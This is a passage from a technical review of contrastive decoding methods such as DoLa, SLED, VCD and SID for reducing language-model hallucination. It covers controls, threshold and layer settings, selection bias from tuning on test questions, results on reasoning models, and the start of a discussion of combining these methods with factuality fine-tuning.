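| VCD, threshold 0.1 | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID, threshold 0.1 | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Threshold 0.1, no contrast | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best on all three models. The threshold alone beat VCD on all three and SID on two, so adding a contrast mostly undid the benefit of the threshold. With 500 descriptions, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, which makes single comparisons uncertain, but the pattern is consistent.

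The threshold works because sampling has many chances to pick an improbable token in a long text. If each token in a 100-token description has a 2 per cent chance of being improbable, 87 per cent of descriptions will contain at least one such token (1 − 0.98^100). At a threshold of 1, only the top token remains, so sampling becomes greedy decoding, apart from near-ties.

Bendre and colleagues also replaced the contrast with random numbers that had the same average and spread, and kept the threshold. The random numbers did at least as well as the differences computed from the image. On LLaVA, 51.4 per cent of descriptions mentioned an absent object with noise matched to VCD, compared with 57.2 per cent with VCD itself. With noise matched to SID, the figure was 51.5 per cent, compared with 51.8 per cent with SID itself.

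On yes-or-no questions, the contrast amounts to adding a number to the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", so the team tried adding the same number for every question. On 9,000 questions about whether an object was in the picture, this raised LLaVA's accuracy to 86.9 per cent, compared with 85.5 under greedy decoding, 85.0 with VCD and 85.9 with SID. The team chose that number using the test questions, but a second comparison does not depend on the choice. Replacing VCD's adjustments with their average raised its accuracy from 85.0 to 86.5. LLaVA answers "yes" to only 41 per cent of the questions, although "yes" is correct for half of them, so any general push towards "yes" helps.

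Yin, Si and Wang had already made a similar argument in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*. According to Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, Yin and colleagues made models say "yes" more often by changing the prompt or the output layer, and without any contrast obtained gains comparable to those of contrastive decoding.

### Measuring the contrast directly

Chen and colleagues built a test that takes the threshold out of the measurement. For each of 2,000 images, the model chooses which of five objects is present, and a program reads the scores before any filtering. For a present object g and an absent object h, the measure is

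margin = [E(g) − A(g)] − [E(h) − A(h)]

where E is the logit with the proper image and A the logit with the spoiled input. A positive margin means that the contrast favours the object in the picture. The table covers LLaVA-1.5 7B, which scored 71.1 per cent without contrast. AvisC, a fourth method, subtracts predictions based only on image parts that attract unusually high attention.

| Method | Average margin | Questions with a positive margin (%) | Accuracy, weight 1 | Accuracy, weight 3 | Errors corrected / introduced |
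|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | −0.03 | 41.6 | 69.2 | 63.3 | 62 / 100 |
| Instruction contrast | 0.39 | 93.6 | 77.5 | 83.2 | 135 / 8 |
| SID | 1.28 | 74.7 | 81.5 | 77.2 | 288 / 81 |
| AvisC | 3.25 | 98.3 | 83.1 | 87.2 | 255 / 15 |

VCD also did poorly here, lowering single-answer accuracy on all four models tested. SID and AvisC raised it on all four, while instruction contrast raised it on two and lowered it on the others. Chen and colleagues conclude that some methods do supply a useful correction.

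That conclusion needs one more control, because the reported accuracies come from sampling. Suppose the spoiled input makes the model rate all five objects equally. The margin then equals the lead that the object actually present already had, and a contrast weight of 1 doubles that lead. With two options, the leading option is sampled 73 per cent of the time if its lead is 1 logit and 88 per cent of the time if its lead is 2. Accuracy rises even though the ranking of the options has not changed, so greedy decoding would choose the same option with or without the contrast.

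AvisC's results on the yes-or-no questions fit this explanation. AvisC made correct "yes" answers more common and false ones less common, as less random sampling would, and raised LLaVA's accuracy from 83.1 to 84.5 per cent. Bendre and colleagues obtained 85.5 per cent from the same model with greedy decoding alone, though their prompts may have differed. AvisC did not help with full descriptions, of which 48.0 per cent contained a hallucination, compared with 46.4 per cent for ordinary sampling and 39.0 per cent for SID.

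### Which controls apply to text

A greedy baseline is the easiest control to carry over, and most of the text studies already have one. The threshold-only control matters when a method samples, and He and colleagues already included it in their tests of DoLa on text. Context-aware decoding has no threshold, so a threshold cannot explain its gains. It also cannot explain any gain that a method makes over greedy decoding.

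The constant closely resembles the length bonus that Da Silva and colleagues used to check DoLa's TruthfulQA scores. It would also suit StrategyQA, where a general shift towards "yes" or "no" could be mistaken for better reasoning.

Random noise of matching size would work with any of the text methods, since it needs only the average and spread of the adjustments. None of the experiments on DoLa, SLED or context-aware decoding discussed so far includes it, and it is unclear whether anyone has tried it on a text-only model. The margin from *CONCOR* would be just as easy to use on text, with a right and a wrong answer replacing the two objects. Measuring it with documents of known accuracy would show how often input contrast moves a model towards the truth and how often merely towards the document.

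## How much the results depend on the settings

Teams that run the same contrastive method on the same model often get different scores, partly because they choose different settings. DoLa needs a bucket, a plausibility threshold (α) and a penalty on repeated words. Model contrast and input contrast need a contrast weight (β), and SLED needs an evolution rate and a number of top tokens to keep. Any test of free-form answers also needs a prompt and a limit on answer length. These settings can matter as much as the method, as the conflicting TruthfulQA results for Gemma 2 suggest.

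LLaMA-7B is the best model for comparing settings because three teams have tested DoLa on it using multiple-choice TruthfulQA. Both teams in the table used the upper half of the layers as the bucket.

| Run on LLaMA-7B | Final softmax | α | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scoring | – | – | 25.7 | 40.6 | 19.2 |
| Chuang and colleagues | no | 0.1 (stated) | 32.2 | 63.8 | 32.1 |
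| Chuang and colleagues | yes | 0.1 (stated) | 31.9 | 52.2 | 28.2 |
| *Steering off Course* | no | 0 | 31.6 | 61.8 | 30.1 |
| *Steering off Course* | yes | 0 | 31.8 | 52.0 | 28.0 |
| *Steering off Course* | yes | 0.1 | 25.5 | 44.1 | 19.3 |

Sakai and colleagues, who followed the original protocol, obtained 34.6, 56.5 and 30.5. All three teams had nearly the same scores without DoLa, so the model and the questions don't explain the disagreement. DoLa's gain on MC2 ranged from 4 to 23 points. On LLaMA-33B, Chuang and colleagues reported a loss of 1.2 points on MC1 and Sakai and colleagues reported a gain of 1.6, though Sakai and colleagues stored the model's weights at lower precision.

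### The threshold in multiple-choice tests

Chuang and colleagues' softmax results are within 0.2 points of the re-run without a threshold on all three scores, and 6 to 9 points above the re-run with the threshold (α) at 0.1, the value their paper states. The original multiple-choice runs therefore very probably had no threshold. The gain on MC1 depends on omitting it. DoLa ranked the best true answer first on 260 of the 817 questions without a threshold and 208 with α at 0.1, compared with 210 under ordinary scoring.

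The threshold does so much damage when a program scores a fixed answer because the program can't replace a word that falls below the cut-off, as a model writing its own text would. Suppose the top token at some position has a probability of 0.50 and the next word of the true answer has 0.04. With α at 0.1, the cut-off is 0.05, so the word fails. The original method then gives it a score of −1000 instead of its ordinary log-probability of −3.2. A false answer whose words all pass will score nearly a thousand higher than the true one, whatever the layers contain.

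Raising the threshold makes more tokens fail it and discards more information. Tokens with probabilities of 0.04 and 0.0001 both get a score of about −1000, although the model rates the first as 400 times as probable. When Da Silva and colleagues raised the threshold α from 0.1 to 0.9, accuracy on FACTOR fell by 3 to 10 points on nine of the ten models and barely changed on Pythia. The lost information would explain most of this pattern. A low threshold can still help by removing tokens with extreme ratios. On Llama 1 7B, going from no threshold to 0.1 raised FACTOR accuracy from 58.8 to 62.5 per cent, but it removed the whole gain on TruthfulQA's MC1 metric.

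The best threshold also varied by model on TruthfulQA. MC1 was highest without a threshold on seven of the ten models, but a threshold of 0.1 raised it from 31.3 to 37.3 on Qwen 2 7B, and Qwen 2 72B did best at 0.5.

At high thresholds, the scores have little to do with what a model knows. Under ordinary scoring, MC2 ranged from 37 for Pythia to 63 for Qwen 2 72B. With α at 0.9, all ten models scored between 45 and 56. Qwen 2 72B scored lowest, and Llama 1 7B, one of the weakest under ordinary scoring, scored highest. MC2 often rose with the threshold while MC1 fell, probably because MC2 rewards exaggerated differences between answers and penalties of 1000 greatly exaggerate them.

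The formula printed in *Steering off Course* probably contains a misprint. It compares the premature layer's probability with the cut-off, while the paper's explanation refers to the final layer's, as in the original method. The same error in the program could undermine this sweep, but on Llama 1 7B with α at 0.1, the re-run's FACTOR score of 62.5 is close to the original 62.0, which would be unlikely if the program had used the wrong layer.

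The sweep does not show which α to use for generated text. Under greedy decoding, raising α only leaves fewer tokens for the contrast to choose from, and at α = 1 the output is the same as without DoLa, apart from ties. A value that sharply lowers a multiple-choice score may therefore be harmless when the model writes its own answer.

### Which layers to subtract

The best bucket depends on the task. Chuang and colleagues found in validation runs that the top bucket worked best for TruthfulQA and the bottom one for FACTOR and GSM8K, on all four LLaMA models and on MPT-7B. They suggest this is because TruthfulQA's answers are short and consist mostly of words that decide whether the answer is true, while FACTOR's sentences contain many ordinary words, which a contrast with higher layers handles less well. For StrategyQA and Vicuna QA, a set of 80 open-ended requests, they used the bucket chosen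 on GSM8K.

This pattern held only partly on other models. In the re-run, with α at 0.1, the top bucket gave the best MC1 on only two of the ten models, Llama 1 7B and Llama 2 70B. Low layers more often had the advantage on FACTOR, as the next table shows for the news set at the same α. Each bucket spans half of the layers in models up to 8B and a quarter in larger ones.

| Model | Ordinary scoring | DoLa, lowest bucket | DoLa, highest bucket |
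|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 58.5 | 62.5 | 53.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 51.3 | 46.4 | 37.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 72.2 | 72.8 | 71.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.8 | 76.1 | 76.0 |
| OLMo 7B | 66.6 | 66.4 | 66.3 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 69.3 | 67.8 | 50.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83.2 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.8 | 85.5 | 85.1 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 82.2 | 80.8 | 61.9 |

Da Silva and colleagues conclude that the settings have little effect on the overall trend. This holds for the gains, since no bucket produced a clear gain outside Llama 1, but the losses depend heavily on the bucket. On half the models, the highest bucket lowered scores by 5 to 20 points compared with ordinary scoring. On Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo, the choice of bucket made almost no difference, as one would expect if the layers DoLa selects contain little information about the next token.

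On TruthfulQA, letting DoLa select from every layer of Llama 3 8B, Mistral or OLMo gave exactly the same three scores as limiting it to the lower half. The selection rule must nearly always have picked a lower-half layer in these models even when all layers were available. On Qwen 2 7B, the scores with every layer matched those with the upper half instead. Giving DoLa a wider range of layers may therefore not change which ones it selects.

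Chuang and colleagues also tried subtracting the same layer at every token. On LLaMA-7B, the 10th layer worked best on one random tenth of GSM8K's training problems, but the 2nd layer worked best on another. Using the 10th layer on that other sample lowered the score. They take this as a reason to let DoLa choose the layer at each token.

Chance could easily have moved the best layer this far. A tenth of the training set is about 750 problems, and the model solves roughly 11 per cent of them, so each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If several layers work about equally well, the one that scores best will change from sample to sample. A fixed layer chosen on separate data beat the dynamic rule in seven of eight comparisons on FACTOR, by 0.5 to 1.3 points, although the best layer often differed between the two data sets. The dynamic rule did better on StrategyQA at all four model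 sizes and on GSM8K at three.

A control that chose layers at random had mixed results on FACTOR. It lowered the accuracy of the three larger LLaMA models by 1.5 to 7.8 points compared with ordinary scoring, so the choice of layer mattered for those models. It raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy by 1.0 point on the Wikipedia set and by 1.7 points on the news set, where DoLa's gain was only about twice as large.

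The rule for choosing a layer within a bucket seems to matter less on some newer models. Sakai and colleagues replaced DoLa's rule with two opposite ones, one selecting the layer that spreads its attention most widely over the preceding text and the other selecting the layer that concentrates it most. On Mistral 7B, both scored 35.0 on MC1, 56.3 on MC2 and 29.9 on MC3, and DoLa's own rule differed only by 0.1 on MC1. But on LLaMA-7B, selecting the layer with the most concentrated attention scored 7 points higher on MC2 than selecting the one with the most widely spread attention.

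### The repetition penalty and the baseline

DoLa as published includes a penalty of 1.2 on repeated words. Chuang and colleagues added it because DoLa tended to repeat sentences in long chains of reasoning. On StrategyQA and GSM8K, the penalty improved DoLa's results but made ordinary decoding worse.

The right baseline therefore depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone choosing between two methods should give each its own best penalty, because applying 1.2 to both would put greedy decoding at a disadvantage. An experimenter who wants to learn what subtracting a layer contributes has to keep the penalty the same and vary only the contrast. Explaining the fall in refusals on TruthfulQA requires this second comparison. The penalty does not affect the multiple-choice results, because scoring fixed answers does not use it.

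### Fixed settings and tuned settings

Published comparisons often report each method at the settings that suit each benchmark. Shi and colleagues measured how much performance on Llama 2 depended on this tuning. They divided each score by the best score any method achieved on that benchmark, so that easy and hard benchmarks would count equally, and averaged the results. They then repeated the calculation with each method's best single setting, judged by its average across all benchmarks.

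Model contrast lost 9.4 per cent of its average performance on Llama 2 7B and 3.4 per cent on the chat version. Sampling with an adjustable temperature lost 11.6 and 3.9 per cent. The smaller losses on the chat model fit its greater confidence. One contrastive method was less sensitive to the settings. It subtracts the predictions of a simple word-sequence model built from the text so far, and it stayed among the top three methods on the base model with either kind of setting.

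Shi and colleagues also tried more settings for some methods than for others. They tried two buckets for DoLa, five contrast weights for model contrast and nine temperatures for sampling, while greedy decoding has nothing to tune. The best values changed with model size and with the precision of the stored weights, so a setting found on a small model may not suit a larger one. For a chatbot that receives all kinds of requests, the results with one fixed setting are more realistic.

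Tuning SLED's settings did not produce a clear gain on newer models, even on the benchmark used for tuning. Zhang and colleagues re-ran SLED on five of these models with settings they had chosen by results on GSM8K. On that benchmark, it scored 0.4 to 0.8 points higher than greedy decoding on four models and 1.4 points lower on DeepSeek-V2-Lite Chat. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so all of these differences are about the size of the standard error or smaller.

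For DoLa, the same team used the ready-made version in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used software library for running language models, and chose between a low and a high bucket of layers. Using shared code removes many differences between teams, but users still have to choose a bucket to suit their questions, and the best one differs between short answers and long passages.

### How choosing the best result creates a gain

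Choosing the best of several settings by their scores on the test questions inflates the reported result. Even a method with no real effect will turn some wrong answers into right ones and some right answers into wrong ones, and the two will rarely cancel exactly. On 817 questions, the difference from the baseline might have a standard error of about 1.55 points, the figure calculated earlier from Sun's results.

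The invented example below has four settings, none of which has a real effect. The table shows the measured gain for each setting, in percentage points, on each half of the questions and on all of them.

| Setting | First half | Second half | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3.6 | +0.2 | +1.9 |
| B | −1.4 | +2.6 | +0.6 |
| C | +0.9 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| D | −2.6 | −1.0 | −1.8 |

A team that tests all four settings and reports the best, setting A, would report a gain of 1.9 points, although A would on average gain nothing on new questions. Held-out tuning avoids this by choosing the setting on one set of questions and scoring it on another. Setting A does best on the first half of the questions and gains 0.2 points on the second. Setting B does best on the second half and loses 1.4 points on the first. The average held-out gain is −0.6 points, but over many repetitions it would average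 zero, the true effect.

If the errors of k settings are independent, the probability that at least one of them beats the baseline by luck is

1 − (1/2)^k

and the expected gain of the best one is the standard error multiplied by a number that grows slowly with k.

| Settings tried | Chance that the best beats the baseline (%) | Expected gain of the best (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 75 | 0.9 |
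| 4 | 94 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 99.8 | 2.3 |
| 24 | over 99.9 | 3.0 |

In practice, the gains from different settings are correlated, because the settings share a model, a baseline and a set of questions. If every pair of gains has a correlation ρ, the expected gain of the best setting is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, the expected gain of the best of nine settings would be 1.6 points instead of 2.3. Trying more settings that always produce the same answers adds no bias.

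Da Silva and colleagues tried nine combinations per model on TruthfulQA: four buckets with α at 0.1, then five other values of α for the best bucket. Because they picked the winner on the test questions, luck might have added up to about 2 points. Llama 1 7B gained 6.1 points and Pythia 3.6, so selection alone probably doesn't explain either gain. Most of the other models gained less than half a point or lost ground, even though the selection favoured DoLa. The table's figures are upper limits, since several of these models' settings gave nearly identical scores.

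The same bias affects the small gains on factual recall that Yu and colleagues found with the better of two buckets. The standard error on TriviaQA is about 0.4 points, so choosing the better of two independent results would add roughly 0.2 points, and DoLa's largest gain there was 0.3. But a wider search does not guarantee a large apparent gain. Huang and colleagues tried 24 configurations on confident errors, and none of those they permitted produced a net gain of more than 4 answers out of 400.

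### What held-out tuning has to include

Chuang and colleagues chose DoLa's buckets on held-out data. For TruthfulQA, they split the questions in half and used each half to pick the bucket for the other. They picked the same bucket from both halves at every model size. For FACTOR, they used the news and Wikipedia sets as the two halves, which was a stricter test because the chosen bucket had to work on a different kind of text.

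This procedure did not cover the decision to omit the softmax. Omitting it added 11.6 points to MC2 on LLaMA-7B, far more than a lucky choice of bucket is likely to add. Testing on held-out questions alone would not have revealed the problem, because a length bonus also raises scores on new TruthfulQA questions.

Held-out tuning estimates how well a method will do for someone who has labelled questions similar to the ones they will use it on. Chuang and colleagues had no validation set for Vicuna QA, so they used the bucket chosen on GSM8K, and most users would have to make a similar guess. A fair test for those users would fix every setting in advance on one group of benchmarks, score the method on others, and give the baseline as many tuning runs as the contrastive method.

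## Reasoning models and chain-of-thought tasks

Most of the tests so far scored a listed answer or a fairly short reply. A reasoning model may write ten thousand tokens before it answers, which gives a contrastive method far more chances to help or do damage. Three questions are easy to confuse: whether contrast helps on tasks that need reasoning, whether an instruction-tuned model becomes more factual when told to reason, and whether contrast makes a trained reasoning model more factual. Experiments give useful answers to the first two but almost none to the third.

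### Contrast on reasoning tasks

In the original experiments, where the models wrote out their steps before answering (a chain of thought), DoLa changed GSM8K scores by −0.3 points on LLaMA-7B, +1.3 at 13B, +1.7 at 33B and +2.8 at 65B. Only the gain at 65B is clearly larger than the standard error of a single score. In later tests by Shi and colleagues, the effect depended on training stage, with every chat version of Llama 2 scoring lower and the base versions holding steady or improving.

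Model contrast has produced conflicting results on the same problems. O'Brien and Lewis raised LLaMA-65B's score by about 6 points by contrasting it with a smaller model of 1.5 billion parameters. Chuang and colleagues tried seven smaller models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, and every one lowered LLaMA-65B's score, by 4 to 12 points. Unlike O'Brien and Lewis, they scored tokens only by the ratio of the two models' probabilities. That may explain the conflict, though the smaller models in the two studies also had different training data.

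GSM8K is a weak test of factual recall, because each problem supplies the facts it needs. StrategyQA requires both factual recall and inference. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the answer depends on whether the comedian Josh Blue could take part in the Paralympics. Under both greedy decoding and SLED, the model correctly wrote that the games are for athletes with disabilities, then concluded that Blue could not take part. It either failed to recall that he has a disability or failed to use that fact.

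### Telling an instruction-tuned model to reason

Sun compared greedy decoding with two prompting methods that don't use contrastive decoding. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model reasons before it answers. In self-critique, it criticises its first answer and then rewrites it. The scores in the table are percentages.

| Model and method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, greedy | 61.1 | 36.6 | 75.6 |
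| with chain of thought | 73.0 | 56.0 | 81.2 |
| with self-critique | 64.1 | 37.0 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, greedy | 76.1 | 39.0 | 62.8 |
| with chain of thought | 75.5 | 68.5 | 78.8 |
| with self-critique | 82.0 | 69.5 | 63.7 |

Chain-of-thought prompting raised Llama's scores by 12 points on TruthfulQA, 19 on HaluEval and 6 on TriviaQA. Qwen's score fell by 0.6 points on TruthfulQA but rose by 30 on HaluEval and 16 on TriviaQA. The TriviaQA results matter most for factual recall, where DoLa had changed the scores of four other tuned models by at most 0.3 points. Sun used 500 TriviaQA questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and chance is unlikely to explain either gain. Scoring could still explain part of the gains. If the grader accepted any output that contained the right name, a chain of thought that mentioned several candidates would have an advantage.

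The HaluEval gains are harder to interpret. Sun describes the task as detecting hallucinations. If that meant labelling each answer right or wrong, guessing would score about 50 per cent, so greedy scores of 37 and 39 would suggest a bias towards one label or a problem with the answer format. In that case, reasoning might have fixed the format without improving the model's knowledge.

To check whether longer answers explained the TruthfulQA gain, Sun asked Llama to think briefly and reply in one or two sentences, with a limit of 64 tokens. The answers averaged 245 characters, compared with 554 under greedy decoding, and scored 75.0 per cent, so extra length can't explain the gain. Sun attributes it to reasoning, but short answers also contain fewer claims that could be false, and no control asked for equally short answers without reasoning. Another variant does support Sun's view. When the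 model answered first and explained afterwards, its score fell by 1.5 points, so reasoning seems to help only if it comes before the answer.

The 12-point gain on TruthfulQA was apparently measured on 200 questions, because the same score of 73.0 appears in Sun's comparison of prompts on that sample. Self-critique gained 12.5 points on the sample, or a net 25 answers. On all 817 questions it gained 3.1 points, which is also a net 25 answers (68 wins and 43 losses). If the 200 questions were part of the 817 and Sun used the same prompt and judge, self-critique had no net gain on the other 617. The chain-of-thought gain might shrink similarly on the full benchmark.

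Sun did not apply DoLa to chain-of-thought answers, so the experiment can't show whether contrastive decoding would add to the gain from reasoning.

### DoLa on models trained to reason

*Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues, 2026) tests DoLa on reasoning models as a baseline for its own method. The table covers Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL. AIME is an American mathematics competition, MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. Each cell gives the average accuracy over 16 runs, first with ordinary sampling and then with DoLa.

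| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | MiMo-7B-RL |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 76.5 → 76.3 | 65.2 → 67.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 74.2 → 72.1 | 59.2 → 59.2 |
| GSM8K | 95.2 → 95.1 | 94.2 → 94.2 |
| MATH-500 | 97.9 → 97.9 | 95.4 → 95.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 63.7 → 64.4 | 51.4 → 51.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 61.8 → 61.3 | 56.0 → 55.6 |
| Average | 78.2 → 77.8 | 70.2 → 70.5 |

DoLa made practically no difference. GPQA-Diamond comes closest to a test of knowledge, although its questions also require reasoning. DoLa's gains on it were 0.7 and 0.5 points, while the difference between two such averages can have a standard error of up to 1.2 points from sampling alone.

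With DoLa, the share of GPQA questions that Qwen got right at least once in 16 attempts rose from 83.3 to 87.4 per cent. This is weak evidence of better knowledge, because a model that guessed at random among four options would get 99 per cent of the questions right at least once (1 − 0.75^16).

The models' confidence helps explain why DoLa did so little. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the final layer typically gives its top token a probability above 90 per cent. At about that level, DoLa's usual threshold excludes every other token. Tan and colleagues attribute this confidence to reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a problem over failed ones and so concentrates probability on a few continuations.

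When the final layer's prediction is uncertain, the paper's own method adds the predictions of nearby earlier layers, whereas DoLa subtracts those of one earlier layer. This raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average from 78.2 to 79.3, a small gain but larger than DoLa's.

*Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), written by two of SLED's developers, gives an example of how an earlier layer could help. A customer buys six toys at 10 tokens each, with 10 per cent off for buying four or more. After "6 x 10", the model tends to write "=", which leaves out the discount. Many middle layers favour "x" instead, which leads to the correct calculation, 6 x 10 x 0.9 = 54. Suppose the final layer gives "=" a probability of 0.55 and "x" 0.40, while a middle layer gives them 0.30 and 0.60. DoLa's ratios of final-layer to middle-layer probability would be 1.83 for "="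 and 0.67 for "x", so subtracting that layer would strengthen the mistake.

### Contrast at uncertain tokens

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking by Subtraction*, apply contrast only where a reasoning model is unsure. They measure confidence at each position as

C = −(1/k) × Σ log P(x)

with the sum running over the k most probable tokens. The value is high when one token dominates, because the others then have tiny probabilities. With k = 3, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.01 give a confidence of 2.6, while 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20 give 1.2.

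The program compares each value with those of recent tokens. It keeps a second copy of the reasoning, in which a meaningless placeholder replaces every token that the model chose with unusually high confidence. When confidence at the next position is unusually low, the program combines the predictions from the two copies:

new logit = (1 + β) × logit from the full text − β × logit from the blanked text

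The method leaves the prediction unchanged everywhere else. It is a form of input contrast that uses the model's own reasoning in place of the document.

Tang and colleagues tested it on four mathematics competitions, using Qwen3 models and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. The table gives average accuracy over eight runs, first with ordinary sampling and then with the contrast.

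| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BRUMO 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 73.3 → 77.1 | 63.8 → 67.9 | 61.7 → 65.0 | 42.9 → 46.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.8 → 78.8 | 67.9 → 71.7 | 69.6 → 72.5 | 44.6 → 47.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.6 → 81.7 | 68.8 → 73.8 | 72.8 → 75.0 | 49.2 → 50.8 |

A larger Qwen3 model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 82.1 to 85.0 (30 billion parameters). A single gain of this size is weak evidence. AIME has 30 problems, so a gain of 3.3 points over eight runs is eight more correct answers out of 240. But all twelve scores in the table rose, which is unlikely to be luck.

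The confidence cut-offs were chosen on AIME 2025 itself. The three gains on that test average 4.3 points with the chosen cut-offs, compared with 2.7 points across all four cut-offs tried. The chosen cut-offs were then kept for the other competitions, where the gains average 3.1 points. The improvement on mathematics therefore does not depend on tuning to the test questions.

The gain may not depend on the content of the contrast either. The baseline samples at a temperature of 0.6, and the model's prediction is flatter with the blanked text than with the full text. Subtracting the flatter prediction makes sampling less random, as it does in context-aware decoding. Tan and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Thinking did worse at higher temperatures, so less randomness could account for some of the gain. Lowering the temperature at the same uncertain tokens, without any contrast, would test this.

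None of the four benchmarks measures factual recall. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mainly mathematics and that the method's value on more general tasks is still unknown.

### What changes in a long chain of thought

Even rare mistakes add up over a long text. Suppose contrastive decoding replaces one token in 10,000 with a harmful one. A 50-token answer would contain such a token 0.5 per cent of the time, but a chain of 10,000 tokens would contain at least one 63 per cent of the time. None of the experiments above counts these substitutions. DoLa's nearly unchanged scores on reasoning models suggest that the substitutions are rare or that the models recover from them.

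DoLa's repetition penalty could also interfere with a chain of thought, which has to repeat numbers, variable names and possible answers. The usual penalty makes a token with a logit of 20 about 28 times less probable relative to unpenalized tokens. Chuang and colleagues measured the penalty's effect on the first LLaMA models, but no one seems to have made a comparable measurement on a trained reasoning model.

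Self-correction is better studied. *DoubtLess* (Luo and Chen, 2026) examined how Qwen3-32B checks its own work. In correct chains, between 32 and 69 per cent of the text came after the right answer first appeared, depending on the benchmark. Much of that text repeated earlier checks, but some checks helped, such as one that restored a wrongly excluded solution to an AIME problem. Blocking 17 words that tend to open a new check, such as "wait" and "however", lowered accuracy by 14.4 points on AIME 2025 but by only 0.3 on GPQA-Diamond.

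Their own method uses contrast to shorten the chain. Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, reads the large model's reasoning twice, once with an instruction to be brief and once with an instruction to check every step. The new logit for the large model is

large model's logit + β × (brief logit − thorough logit)

with β at 5. The chains became 31 per cent shorter, while accuracy fell by 0.9 points overall and by 2.4 on GPQA-Diamond. Luo and Chen do not count either loss as significant.

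They also ran a version of the random-noise control that Bendre and colleagues had used on models that read images. When they applied the same adjustments to randomly chosen candidate tokens, the length changed by only 1 per cent. The content of the contrast therefore caused the shortening, which shows that contrast can steer a reasoning model. However, the method is designed for brevity rather than factuality, and the benchmarks cover mathematics, science and programming.

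### The missing test of factual recall

No published experiment appears to have tested DoLa, SLED or model contrast for factual recall on a reasoning model with thinking turned on. The closest is Google's post on SLED, in which Rashtchian and Juan report better factual accuracy on several models, including GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model. They describe tests on FACTOR and TruthfulQA but do not mention a thinking mode, and the multiple-choice tests do not require the model to write any reasoning.

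The gap matters because training a model to reason does not reliably make it more factual. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) compares DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with similar models not trained to reason. Both reasoning models hallucinated more on all six benchmarks, which call for long answers. QwQ-32B's factual precision was 38.3 per cent, compared with 51.4 per cent for Qwen-2.5-32B, although QwQ-32B's answers were more detailed.

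On short questions, by contrast, *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports that four models trained first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning did better on both SimpleQA and TriviaQA, but models that had only one of these stages usually did worse. Thinking itself may matter less than the training. In the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), DeepSeek-V3.1 correctly answered 67.9 per cent of a set of obscure factual questions without thinking and 71.2 per cent with thinking, and the error ranges overlap.

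Researchers could test this directly by running Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA and SimpleQA with thinking on and applying DoLa to the reasoning only, the final answer only, or both. Comparing the results would show whether DoLa helps the model recall a fact while it reasons or only changes how it words the conclusion.

Outsiders can't run such a test on closed models. DoLa and SLED need the middle layers' results and the output matrix, which companies that sell access to closed models don't provide. Model contrast needs every token's score at each step. Some services return probabilities for a few top tokens, which might allow a rough version of input contrast but not layer contrast. Anyone can download the weights of Qwen3 and the smaller DeepSeek-R1 models, so limited access doesn't explain the lack of a recall test on them.

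## Combining decoding changes with retrieval and factuality fine-tuning

Giving a model documents to read or training it to prefer accurate answers can also make it more factual, and both methods have produced larger gains than DoLa has on recent models. The practical question is therefore often whether contrastive decoding adds anything for a user who already has one of them.

### Four scores for two changes

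Testing two changes together takes four scores: one with neither change, one with each change alone, and one with both. In an invented example, a model scores 60 per cent with neither, 64 with contrastive decoding alone and 70 with fine-tuning alone. With both, it would score 74 if the two gains added up in full, and less if they overlapped.

| Outcome | Score with both | Gain from contrast after fine-tuning | Interaction |
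|---|---|---|---|
| The gains add up | 74 | +4 | 0 |
| The gains overlap | 71 | +1 | −3 |
| The changes conflict | 67 | −3 | −7 |
| The changes reinforce each other | 77 | +7 | +3 |

The last column is

interaction = both − contrast alone − fine-tuning alone + neither

A user who has already fine-tuned a model needs only the third column. The interaction helps show whether the two changes correct different errors, but it is harder to measure because it combines four scores. If each score has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the interaction has a standard error of 3 points. Scores also cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a negative interaction near that limit may only mean that few errors were left to correct.

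### DoLa on a fine-tuned model

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, obtained all four scores for Llama 1 7B and Llama 2 7B. They sampled several answers to each training prompt and scored them with an automated version of FActScore. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, they treated the higher-scoring answer as the better one.

They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Write T for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and R for the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. Training reduces

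loss = −log σ(λ × [log(T(better)/R(better)) − log(T(worse)/R(worse))])

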